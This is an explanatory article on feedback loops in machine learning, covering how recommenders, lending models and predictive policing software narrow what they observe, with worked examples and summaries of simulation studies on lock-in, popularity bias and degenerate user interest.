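# Feedback loops that narrow what an AI system perceives

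## Learning from inputs the system has shaped

A feedback loop in machine learning is a cycle in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from or acts on. A video site records what people watch, but people mostly watch what the site has shown them. A bank learns about repayment from the customers it chose to lend to. Language models now train partly on text that earlier models wrote, which can lead to a loss of variety over generations that researchers call model collapse. In all these cases, the system's past behaviour affects what it can learn next, and it may end up with a narrow picture of the world even though the world is as varied as before.

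Researchers in several fields study such cycles under different names, including degenerate feedback loops, hidden feedback loops, and performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the outcomes they predict. "Representational lock-in", which is not an established term, describes the end state that people worry about.

### The loop, step by step

A system observes only some of the world's people, tastes and experiences, because only some people use the service and only some items appear on the page. It records what it observes as clicks, repayments or arrests, and training turns these records into a model. The model's outputs, such as rankings or loan decisions, then help determine what the system records next.

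*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a distinction from control engineering to identify the systems that have this problem. A system is closed-loop if its outputs feed back into its inputs, and open-loop otherwise. Retraining alone does not close the loop. A rain forecasting system that retrains every night on the day's weather is still open-loop, because its forecasts do not affect the weather.

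In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) define a recommender's feedback loop as one in which people's choices determine the data that train the recommender, and the recommender's outputs influence their later choices. In their simulation, users shop or listen for a period, the recommender retrains on everything they did, and the next period begins with new ranked lists.

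These are working definitions, and other authors define the terms differently. *Mediated input* is data that reaches a system only after the system's earlier outputs have selected or altered it. A click on a recommended song is mediated input, while a search for a song the listener heard at a friend's house is much less so. *Closure* is the degree to which a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs, and it is complete when no other input reaches the system.

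Closure can be hard to measure. In a simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, a user picks from the recommender's list with probability η, called the adoption rate, and otherwise from a set of items the user already has in mind. Of the items in that set, 40 percent are there because they are popular with everyone and 40 percent because this user has chosen them before. Both tallies include earlier picks from the recommender's list. The loop has little influence on the other 20 percent, which are random items new to the user. So whenever η is above zero, it understates the system's closure, because earlier recommendations influence some of the choices that the simulation counts as autonomous.

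*Representation* is the way a system encodes its inputs, which determines what differences between situations it can still detect. A music service that stores one favourite genre per listener cannot distinguish jazz for work from jazz for a party. *Lock-in* is a state that the data a system now receives will not correct, even though evidence that would correct it exists. The term does not cover a system that is ignorant because no such evidence exists, or one that corrects itself slowly because little of that evidence reaches it.

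### A two-point difference in clicks

A hypothetical news service starts by showing stories on four topics equally often: sport, politics, health and science. Readers click on 30 percent of the sport stories they see and 28 percent of the stories on each other topic, and these rates never change. After each round, the service sets each topic's share of the page to the share of clicks it received in that round.

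After *n* rounds, sport's share is 1 / (1 + 3 × (28/30)ⁿ).

| Rounds | Sport's share | Share of each other topic | Clicks per 100 stories shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 28.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 28.8 |
| 20 | 57% | 14% | 29.1 |
| 50 | 91% | 3% | 29.8 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 30.0 |

Readers' tastes have not changed, and the click log is accurate. Yet by round 50 the service has nearly stopped showing three topics that readers like almost as much as sport, and has gained a little over one click per hundred stories. This happens because the click count depends both on how much readers like a topic and on how often the service showed it. Dividing clicks by displays would have given 30 clicks per hundred displays for sport and 28 for each of the other topics in every round. Splitting the page in proportion to those rates would have kept sport at 26 percent.

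The service is not yet locked in at round 50. If a health scare lifts the click rate for health stories to 35 percent, health still has 3 percent of the page, so the service records the extra clicks, and health overtakes sport 23 rounds later. But suppose the service also drops any topic whose share falls below 5 percent. Politics, health and science then all disappear in round 42. When the scare comes, the page has no health stories, and the log continues to show clicks only on sport. This is lock-in and not just narrowness, because the service no longer collects evidence that readers would give at once if asked.

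### What exactly has narrowed

People who write about these loops often say that a system "narrows" without saying what. At least three different things can.

One thing that can narrow is the data the system receives. In the news example, science stories fall from a quarter of the logged displays to a thirtieth. Whether the data has narrowed can depend on whether diversity is measured for each person or for everyone together. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which models an online shop, found that the loop broadened what each person bought while concentrating total demand on fewer items.

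A model's representation, the set of distinctions it keeps, can also narrow. The news service's model consists of four numbers, one per topic. It can tell sport from science as well in round 100 as in round 1, so its representation has not narrowed even though its data have narrowed enormously. It could never tell football from chess, however varied its data. A larger model that retrains on its recent log might well lose distinctions that the log no longer requires it to make, but finding out requires examining the model, not only the log.

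A recommender's log can make it look as if users' interests or beliefs have changed when they have not. In the example, users' interests and beliefs are assumed to stay fixed, yet the log looks exactly like the record of a public losing interest in science. Pagan and colleagues make the same point about viewing time, which many recommenders use as a measure of interest. How long a person spends on some kind of content depends on how much of it the recommender offered, whether or not the person's interests have changed. To show that people have changed, a study needs some measure of them that the recommender did not produce, such as a survey or their behaviour elsewhere.

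Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and much disagreement about filter bubbles comes from assuming that it is.

### Five places where the loop can close

Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops by the part of the process that the system's decision changes. They found five kinds, which cover every example in the 24 papers they reviewed. They also simulated each kind on a platform that has 1,000 users in two groups and recommends a single item to anyone whose predicted chance of clicking on it exceeds one half. Because the settings are made up, the results show what each mechanism can do, but not how often it does so in practice.

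In a *sampling* loop, the system's decisions change who appears in its data. Voice assistants have understood non-native speakers less well than native ones. If the frustrated users give up, the maker receives recordings mostly from native speakers. Training on those recordings makes the product even worse for everyone else, and the data no longer includes the people who could have shown the fault. In the simulation, users who got no recommendation quit, and new users resembled those who remained. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed at that size.

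An *individual* loop changes the person using the system. For example, the articles that a news recommender picks shift a reader's opinion on a political question, and the recommender then picks articles to suit the new opinion. The simulated users polarised, with keen users becoming keener and lukewarm users losing interest. The simulation assumes that each decision pushes a user's interest further in the direction it already points, so this result is unsurprising.

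A *feature* loop changes what the system measures about a person without changing the person. A lender approves a loan partly on the applicant's credit score. The score rises if the borrower repays and falls if they default, and the next lender uses the new score. This kind of loop can correct errors. In one simulation, Pagan and colleagues began with one group's interest systematically underestimated, and the error disappeared as new clicks came in. They conclude that feedback loops may perpetuate, reinforce or reduce a bias.

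The *ML model* loop (ML for machine learning) changes which results enter the training data. An employer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and predictive policing software records crime only where police patrolled. On the simulated platform, the model soon became accurate for the group that often received the recommendation but stayed inaccurate for the other group much longer. It eventually improved for the second group because noise in the click records occasionally pushed one of its members over the threshold, so the platform showed that person the item and the model learned from the result. With less noise, the model would have taken longer to improve for this group.

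Finally, an *outcome* loop changes the result itself. For example, a bank judges an applicant risky and grants the loan at a higher interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, and a default is then recorded as confirmation of the bank's judgment. In the simulation, a recommendation made a click more likely, and the lack of one made it less likely. The model came to predict clicks well but persistently misjudged how interested users were, in opposite directions for the two groups.

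Individual and outcome loops are easy to confuse from outside because a recommendation raises consumption in both. In an individual loop the person comes to want the recommended item more, while in an outcome loop they click because the item was in front of them. Real systems also combine kinds of loop, and lending can involve all five at once. Some loops also have what Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial form, in which people respond strategically to the decision rule, as when applicants drill for an admissions test without becoming better prepared for college.

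The classification by Pagan and colleagues does not separate the data a model receives from the distinctions it keeps. They treat all of model development as one block that takes in records and produces a prediction rule. That may be enough for studying fairness in lending, but much of the argument about whether a system can still tell situations apart concerns what happens inside that block.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

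Public worry about personalised media is older than most of this research, but the idea was first promoted as a benefit. In the early 1990s Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, was promoting newspapers that a computer would assemble for each reader. A 1993 paraphrase of his idea in the magazine InfoWorld already included the main ingredient, an electronic model of each reader that is built with the reader's help or by observing behaviour and then filters the news. In his book *Being Digital* (1995), Negroponte called the product "The Daily Me". He also described a counterpart, "The Daily Us", for Sunday afternoons when people would like to come across things they never knew interested them, and imagined a knob like a volume control with which readers could turn personalisation up or down. Both passages are in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet.

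Eli Pariser, an American political activist, began *The Filter Bubble* (2011) with Google's decision in December 2009 to customise search results for every user. He coined the title term for the combined effect of such filters. In an interview on the day of publication, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he defined it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". Unlike readers of Negroponte's newspaper, people in a filter bubble do not choose to enter it and cannot see its edges. Pariser's conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed, and he believed this was because he clicked on them less than on his liberal ones. In his talk *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, he said that "you don't actually see what gets edited out". Facebook's data was limited too, because he could not click on posts it had stopped showing him.

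His evidence was thin, consisting of his own feed and the search results a few friends sent him. Barlacchi and colleagues report that even large experiments since then have reached opposite conclusions. The term "filter bubble" describes what a system shows a person. Many people use *echo chamber* as a synonym, but it is better kept for the reinforcement of a person's interests or beliefs by repeated exposure to similar content.

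Pariser described the two together as the "you loop". A click brings more articles on a topic, and the articles make the reader care more about it. But his best example involves only the first effect. Someone looks up an old girlfriend on Facebook out of mild curiosity. Her posts begin to fill the feed, and the user clicks on some of them, which seems to confirm the system's guess that the user is interested in her. The user is still only mildly curious, but her posts crowd out those of people the user cares about more. Matt Cohler, an early Facebook employee, explained this to Pariser as a local-maximum problem, like that of a walker who always steps uphill, stops on the first foothill and never reaches the mountain. This is an early description of lock-in. Pariser concluded that if Netflix has classified a viewer as a fan of romantic comedies, it should occasionally offer *Blade Runner*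 to try to disprove that classification. Machine-learning researchers call this exploration, which means choosing some options for what the system can learn from them rather than because they look best.

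## Systems that see results only for what they chose

Pariser's advice that Netflix should occasionally offer *Blade Runner* addresses *selective observation*, in which a system sees results only for the options it chose. A parole board, for example, never learns how a prisoner it refused to release would have behaved outside.

A system that sees results only for what it chose can correct some mistakes but not others. If a bank overestimates how reliably a group of borrowers will repay, it lends to them, loses money and lowers its estimate. If it underestimates them, it stops lending and gets no new repayment records that could correct the mistake. Both can happen without any change in the borrowers or the rest of the world.

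### A better option that fails once

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A succeeds 60 percent of the time and option B 50 percent, and these rates never change. The system tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher observed success rate, breaking ties by coin toss. Researchers call this rule greedy.

| First try of A | First try of B | Probability | What the system does next |
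|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | Picks A for ever |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | Picks B for ever |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | Tosses coins until one option succeeds, then picks that option for ever |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% | May switch several times before settling |

If A fails and B succeeds, A's average is zero and B's stays above zero whatever happens later, so the system never tries A again. After a thousand more rounds, it has an accurate estimate for B, about 50 percent, but its estimate for A is still zero, based on one try. This is lock-in, because the system's own choices prevent the few extra tries of A that would expose the mistake.

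The 20 percent is a lower bound on the chance of ending up stuck with the worse option, because the last two rows of the table can also have that result. If both options fail on the first try, B is the first to succeed 5 times out of 11, which adds 9 percentage points. If both succeed on the first try, A may then fail twice while B fails once, leaving A's average at a third and B's at a half. From there, B's average has a 38 percent chance of staying above a third for ever.

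A greedy rule eventually settles on one option. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) proves this for two options. If the rule kept returning to both, both averages would approach the true rates, and it would then stop picking the worse one. While the rule picks one option, its estimate for the other doesn't change. For the rule to settle on B, its estimate for A must therefore stay below B's true rate of 50 percent. If that estimate were 55 percent, B's average would eventually drop below it and the rule would try A again.

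More tries at the start make lock-in less likely but do not rule it out. After ten tries of each option, A still has fewer successes than B about one time in four. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) includes an exercise to prove that the chance of never trying the better option again is at least proportional to the gap between the two success rates. That can be far higher than the chance that the better option fails all its initial tries.

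*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) found that when there are many options and little time, greedy choice can beat standard methods that deliberately explore, because some good option will probably do well on its first try. A music service with thousands of similar songs loses little by wrongly discarding half the good ones. But the musicians who made those songs may lose a great deal, and so may a job applicant whom an employer rejects in the same way.

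Real systems also generalise from one option to others, which creates another way to get stuck. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) analyses what it calls a decoy option. For example, a music service might wrongly conclude from a few early plays that a listener likes pop best and dislikes jazz. It then plays pop, which the listener enjoys exactly as much as the service predicted. The new data never reveal the mistake, because the service is wrong only about the music it no longer plays.

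### Patrols and the records they produce

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. PredPol, the best-known product, borrowed its model from earthquake science. Each recorded crime raises the predicted risk nearby for a while, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes Haskins's remark that earthquake scientists "have seismographs everywhere". Police have no equivalent, because officers discover crime only where they go.

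In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled predictive policing with one officer, two regions and an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in region A and each black ball for one in region B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the region it stands for. The chance of finding a crime there equals the region's true crime rate. If the officer finds one, he or she adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. The officer is therefore more likely to patrol the region with more recorded crimes, and crimes are recorded only where the officer patrols. The aim is for each region's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

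When the two crime rates are equal, patrols should split evenly, but the urn does not tend toward that split. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, the red share ends up around 60 percent, typically within five points. Lopsided records therefore stay lopsided even though the regions have the same crime rate. An officer who chose the region by tossing a coin would eventually learn that the rates were equal.

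The urn does worse when the rates are unequal. If the rate is 10 percent in region A and 11 percent in region B, B should get 52 percent of patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them, with probability 1. A visit to B is slightly more likely to produce a record, and each record leads to more visits, so the small advantage compounds as it did for sport in the news example.

This result describes a limit that can take extremely long to reach. An urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour reaches 60 percent black only when it holds about 14,000 balls, and one officer making one visit a day would need more than 300 years to get there. Systems that discard old records can move much faster. PredPol trained on only the last 180 days of records, so Ensign and colleagues ran simulations in which every ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. They used data from Oakland, California,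 that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation of PredPol. One region had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. The first region should have received 61 percent of patrols, but its share rose to 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

### Discarding records to correct the count

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by adding a second draw. After finding a crime, the officer draws another ball and records the crime only if that ball is the other colour. If *p* is the red share, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is *p* × (1 − *p*) × A's crime rate, and the chance of adding a black one is *p* × (1 − *p*) × B's crime rate. Both chances share the factor *p* × (1 − *p*), so the urn gains red and black balls in proportion to the true crime rates.

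For example, suppose both regions have a crime rate of 10 percent, but A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each and discards the other 82. Survey statisticians get the same effect without discarding records by giving less weight to observations that were more likely to enter the sample.

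PredPol's software doesn't need to change, because the correction only filters the records that go in. In simulations of a year of policing, PredPol's unfiltered predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct split. With filtering, they fluctuated around the correct split but remained noisy. However, these simulations sent the officer to each region with probability proportional to its predicted crime. A department that always patrols the highest-ranked areas may collect no records from the others for the filter to keep.

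### Crimes that residents report

The basic urn leaves out crimes that residents report. Such reports come from both regions wherever the officer is, so they reduce closure. In an extended model, Ensign and colleagues assume that residents' reports and officers' discoveries both reflect the true crime rates. Region A's long-run share of patrols is then

(1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − *s*κ )

where *s* is A's true share of crime. κ is the sum of the two regions' reporting rates divided by the amount by which B's discovery rate exceeds A's, after multiplying each by its weight in the data. With crime rates of 10 and 11 percent and equal weights for reports and discoveries, κ is 21. Region B then gets 53.6 percent of patrols, when it should get 52.4. Without reports it would have got everything.

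Ensign and colleagues stress that reports weaken the runaway feedback without removing it, and their simulated PredPol remained prone to it even with many reports. In the urn model, though, the remaining error is small, at least when the rates are this close. This result depends heavily on assuming that people report crime equally readily everywhere. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe work by Akpinar and colleagues that drops this assumption and uses the victimisation and reporting rates of districts in Bogotá. The simulated software predicted fewer hot spots where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime there was.

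The urn model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime, and it cannot represent different kinds of crime that police discover at different rates. Semsar and colleagues built a more detailed simulation from Baltimore's crime records, though it too assumes that patrols do not affect crime. They ran PredPol for 300 simulated days in eight settings that differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. They compared it with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many recorded crimes.

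PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, and usually the fairest, but its distribution of patrols across neighbourhoods grew more unequal over time in all eight. Differences between Black and White neighbourhoods did not grow steadily. PredPol's patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when the simulation used all crimes, and towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults. The hot-spot methods also produced feedback loops, so the problem does not depend on sophisticated software. However, the simulation treats the police database as a complete list of crimes, even though past patrols helped to determine what is in it.

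Evidence from actual policing is scarce. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which software chose the hot spots on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. The trial did not test for a feedback loop, because it did not examine where patrols ended up after long use of the software.

### Recommenders trained on their own recommendations

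A recommender faces a milder form of selective observation. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) defines exposure bias as the bias that arises because users can interact only with items they have been shown. In a log of clicks, an item that a user never saw looks the same as one the user saw and ignored.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated what happens when recommenders learn from such logs. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed preferences, and ten new items arrived every round. Each user picked one item per round, based on a nearly accurate estimate of how much they would like it and on its position in the list. Four recommenders used common methods, ranking items by overall popularity, their attributes, what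 a user's friends had chosen, or patterns in everyone's choices (matrix factorisation). A fifth ranked items at random, and an "ideal" one ranked them by each user's true preferences.

In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, they retrained in every round after the tenth, on all the data so far. To measure how alike users had become, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the recommender treated as most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen, and compared the result with the same figure under the ideal recommender.

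When the recommenders were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level seen with the ideal recommender. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the gap kept growing with no benefit to users. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbour's. Users' preferences never changed, so the extra similarity came entirely from what the recommenders showed them.

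Measured homogenisation depends on how users are paired for comparison. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that the recommender's estimate of which users are similar changes whenever it retrains. When users were paired by their true preferences instead, the simulations no longer suggested that every recommender homogenised behaviour more than the ideal one. But Chaney and colleagues also compared randomly paired users, which does not depend on the recommender's estimate, and all four common methods still made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. The popularity method had the largest effect.

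### Popularity bias

*Popularity bias* is the tendency of recommenders to show well-known items disproportionately often. It is hard to measure because some items are popular because they are good. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that a loop can usefully bring a high-quality item to more people, but that it is hard to tell whether an item's popularity came from its quality or from the system. Selective observation makes this harder, since nobody knows how many clicks obscure items would have received with equal exposure.

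The size of the effect depends on the recommender and on what people use it for. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases from 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. (The coefficient is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when one item gets all the sales.) The changes were much smaller on data from the music site Last.fm. The variety of items each user chose fell over time on both sites, even when nobody followed recommendations. The simulated users' habit of returning to popular and familiar items must explain at least part of that fall.

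Popularity bias can also drive away people with unusual tastes. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) model a service whose largest group of users supplies most of the data. The recommender improves for that group and worsens for the others, whose engagement changes in response. They derive conditions under which this must happen and conditions under which the service can keep every group.

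A recommender's average accuracy may not reveal the narrowing. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) describes language models trained to recommend products with rewards based on a conventional recommender's scores. In one test with beauty products, the number of different items that appeared at the top of anyone's list fell from 1,317 to 837, while the share of users whose next item was in the model's top ten fell only from 8.5 to 8.4 percent. But among users whose next item was only moderately popular, that share fell by 9 to 56 percent across four such tests.

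These studies rely on simulations or stored data, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 live experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Each user in the treatment group could receive at most one boosted video. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18 percent of the treatment group saw such a video, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

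The treatment group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent relative to the control group during the campaign and was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity entertainment and related videos, and had shown them too few of these to correct the error until the campaign forced it to show one. If so, the campaign had the same effect as making the system try option A again in the two-option example.

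The lasting change in what the platform recommended supports this explanation. For eight weeks after the boost ended, treated users received more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about cars and books. But the experiment randomised the boost, not the recommender's learning, so the mechanism is an inference. The explanation also fits poorly with the result for celebrity entertainment, whose share of recommendations was only 0.6 percent higher than in the control group over those eight weeks, while the share for games was 3.9 percent higher.

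## Recommenders that change the people they learn from

In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, recommenders made people's choices more alike even though their preferences never changed. But real preferences may change with exposure. A listener may come to love a song after hearing it often, or get sick of it. A recommender that retrains on this listener's clicks is learning tastes it helped form.

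In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) modelled both sides of this loop. They treated the filter bubble separately from the echo chamber so that they could work out how repetition affects a person before asking what difference the recommender makes.

### A model of the user and the recommender

The model follows one user. A number μₜ(a) describes the user's interest in item *a* at step *t*, and it is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. An item can be a single video or a whole category. Each step has four parts:

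1. The recommender uses its internal model, θₜ, to choose which items to show.
2. The user responds, for example by clicking on some of them. The response depends on the user's current interest in those items.
3. The recommender updates θ, using what it showed and how the user responded.
4. The user's interest changes too, depending on the earlier interest, the items shown and the response.

Traditional work on recommenders covers the first three parts. The fourth makes this an individual loop in the classification by Pagan and colleagues.

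Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. They measure the distance as ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, the square root of the summed squared changes across all items. Interest is *weakly degenerate* if, with probability 1, this distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it later shrinks. It is *strongly degenerate* if, with probability 1, the distance goes to infinity and so stays large. If a coin toss moves someone's interest up or down by one point at each step, their interest is weakly but not strongly degenerate, because it eventually passes every level but keeps returning to its starting point.

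Two theorems give conditions for each kind of degeneracy when a recommender shows the same item repeatedly. Interest is weakly degenerate under the first theorem if the next showing always has some chance, however small, of raising interest that is above a certain level and of lowering interest that is below it. The theorem therefore covers even a person whose interest nearly always drifts back to a moderate level, because in unlimited time a long enough run of unlikely steps will carry it past any limit. That could take far longer than a lifetime, so weak degeneracy alone implies little about real people.

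The second theorem adds stronger conditions. No single step can exceed some maximum size, and the average step must be upward by at least a fixed amount once interest is high enough, and downward by at least a fixed amount once it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1. On a bounded scale, such as the probability of a click, this means moving towards one end of the scale. The theorem depends on whether people who are already very keen on something become keener still when they see more of it.

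### When each showing amplifies interest

The simplest version leaves out chance. Each showing of an item changes the user's interest in it according to

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

where *k* sets how strongly a showing amplifies the current interest and *b* is a fixed amount added each time. After *t* showings, if *k* is not zero, interest is (μ₀ + b/k)(1 + k)ᵗ − b/k.

| k | b | Starting interest | After 100 showings | After 500 showings | Long run |
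|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 14.5 | Grows without limit |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.27 | −14.5 | Falls without limit |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0007 | Settles at 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.99 | Settles at 2 |

The people in the first two rows start with almost the same mild interest and end at opposite extremes. For any *k* between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, though if *k* is below −1 it overshoots on alternate showings first. In this model, the recommender can't change *k*, only how quickly the showings add up.

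### Do people tire of repetition?

Many people find that they get bored, which suggests that *k* is negative, at least eventually. Jiang and colleagues derive the consequences of different kinds of user behaviour but do not test how real users behave.

Psychologists have long studied the *mere exposure effect*, in which people come to like something more because they have encountered it before. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, looked for it in the logs of a music-streaming service. They studied 124 songs from seven new albums and 125,000 users who had each encountered at least one of the songs 40 times within two months. They counted a song as listened to if the user let it play for 30 seconds. The probability of listening rose at first, peaked at about 12 exposures and then declined. It declined from the start for songs from 30 classic rock albums, which most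 users presumably knew already. *Ex2Vec* (2023) reports the same two patterns.

In the fitted curve, which only approximates the data, the probability of listening rises by less than one percentage point before it peaks, and by the fortieth exposure it is roughly five points below the peak. The data exclude people who gave up on a song before their fortieth exposure to it, so the figures probably understate how quickly listeners tire.

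If this pattern holds generally, *k* is positive at first and negative later, which the linear model cannot represent. Interest would then stop growing, and the second theorem would not apply. But the pattern describes single songs, and someone can tire of a song while coming to like its genre more. *Ex2Vec* notes that with books and films, repetition appears at a more abstract level than the single item.

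The effect may also differ between people. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, asked paid online workers to read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each from 1 to 9. Forty, chosen at random, saw the series in rotation, while 38 saw all ten comics from one series before moving to the next. If tastes were fixed, the order would make no difference. The sessions lasted under half an hour, yet for three of the series, people who saw them in rotation gave ratings 0.3 to 0.6 points higher on average.

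Participants who did not read comics daily rated every series 0.6 to 1.5 points higher in rotation. Daily readers rated every series 0.4 to 0.7 points higher when it was repeated. The result for daily readers is weak because it compares 17 people with 16, and because the gap between those two groups stayed fairly steady throughout the session, as it would if one group happened to include a few generous raters. Among the less frequent readers, the gap widened over time, which fits with people growing tired of repetition.

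Neither study determines the sign of *k*, because listeners partly chose how often to hear each song, and both groups of comics readers saw each series ten times. A decisive experiment would randomise how often people see an item or category, run for months, and measure their interest outside the recommender, for instance with a survey or a neutral menu. It would need to include people who already like the material a lot, because strong degeneracy depends on how they respond.

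### Five recommenders compared

Jiang and colleagues then assumed that interests can degenerate and simulated how quickly different recommenders cause this. The user starts with a random interest between −1 and 1 in each of 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps, the recommender shows five items, and the user clicks on each with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's interest in that item. This probability is 50 percent when μ is 0 and 95 percent when μ is 3. The user's interest in a shown item changes by δ if they click and by −δ if they don't. Each item has its own fixed δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01.

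The table ranks the recommenders by the average speed of degeneration over 30 runs, fastest first.

| Recommender | Which five items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest δ, which it knows exactly |
| Oracle | Those the user currently likes most, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates in a random draw from the rates that past clicks make plausible |
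| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Items it has never shown, then those with the highest observed click rate plus a bonus for having few showings |
| Random | Any five |

Both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items with every recommender except the random one. Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard exploration methods, slowed this narrowing but did not prevent it. The Oracle, which had perfect information about the user's interests, made them degenerate faster than either method did.

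Interest can go to plus or minus infinity only for items with a positive δ, although Jiang and colleagues write that their second theorem shows this for every item. About half the items have a negative δ. For these, a click lowers interest and the lack of a click raises it, so interest keeps returning to around zero, as with songs that people tire of. The recommendations still narrowed, because the user's interest in some of the other items kept growing and those items took over the page. A recommender can therefore narrow what it shows even when users get bored with much of the catalogue, if it can find the items that don't become boring.

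The Optimal Oracle is a poor model of a commercial recommender because it selects items by δ alone. If the user starts out disliking a fast-changing item, it keeps showing that item while the user comes to dislike it more. The ordinary Oracle is closer to what a service seeking clicks would do, although Jiang and colleagues say that the Optimal Oracle maximises clicks in the long run.

### Noise and new items

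Occasionally trying other options can free a system from lock-in when tastes are fixed, as in the two-option example earlier, but it can speed up degeneration when exposure changes tastes. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the Oracle's scores, so that it sometimes showed items outside the user's top five. Interests degenerated faster with a little noise than with none, but degeneration slowed as they increased the noise further.

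Without noise, the Oracle tends to keep recommending items that the user liked at the start, even if interest in them grows slowly. With noise, it also recommends other items, and any that reinforce interest faster can rise to the top and stay there. On a video service, random trials might uncover a hobby the service had overlooked or the kind of video that most easily becomes a habit, and the click log would record either one as a successful discovery.

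The number of available items also had opposite effects on different recommenders. Larger pools, of up to 10,000 items, slowed degeneration under random choice, Thompson sampling and UCB, but sped it up under both oracles, which had more fast-changing items to choose from. With UCB, the 10,000-item pool mostly delayed degeneration, because UCB had to show every item once before repeating any, which took 2,000 of the 5,000 steps.

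Jiang and colleagues conclude that the best protection is to keep exploring at random while the pool of items grows at least in proportion to time. They reason that interest in an item cannot degenerate if the recommender shows it only a limited number of times. If the pool grows more slowly than the total number of showings, the average number of showings per item rises without limit, so the service cannot keep to any fixed cap.

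The tests ran for 10,000 steps, with pools that started at 100 items and grew to either 600 or about 50,000. Random choice and UCB seemed to stop degeneration even with the slower growth, although UCB's curve still rose slightly. Thompson sampling needed the faster growth to stop it, and the oracles degenerated at both growth rates.

With the slower growth, random choice probably appears to succeed only because of the time limit. Each original item gets about 130 showings in 10,000 steps but would get about 1,800 in a million steps. The drift is slower in this setting, but nothing in the model stops it.

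The faster growth adds five items per step, which is as many as the recommender shows, so the recommender never has to show anything twice. A news site or short-video platform might come close to this, but a bookshop would not. New items also help little if the user's interest attaches to a category such as political videos, because a new political video still belongs to that category.

### Users who are noisy or lose interest

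Real users are less consistent than those in this simulation. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, added two kinds of irregularity to the model. The first is random noise, averaging zero, that moves the user's interest above or below its underlying level at each step. They proved that this noise does not prevent the loop as long as the recommender eventually settles on the same items. In simulations of 2,000 steps, stronger noise slowed the growth of interest but did not stop it.

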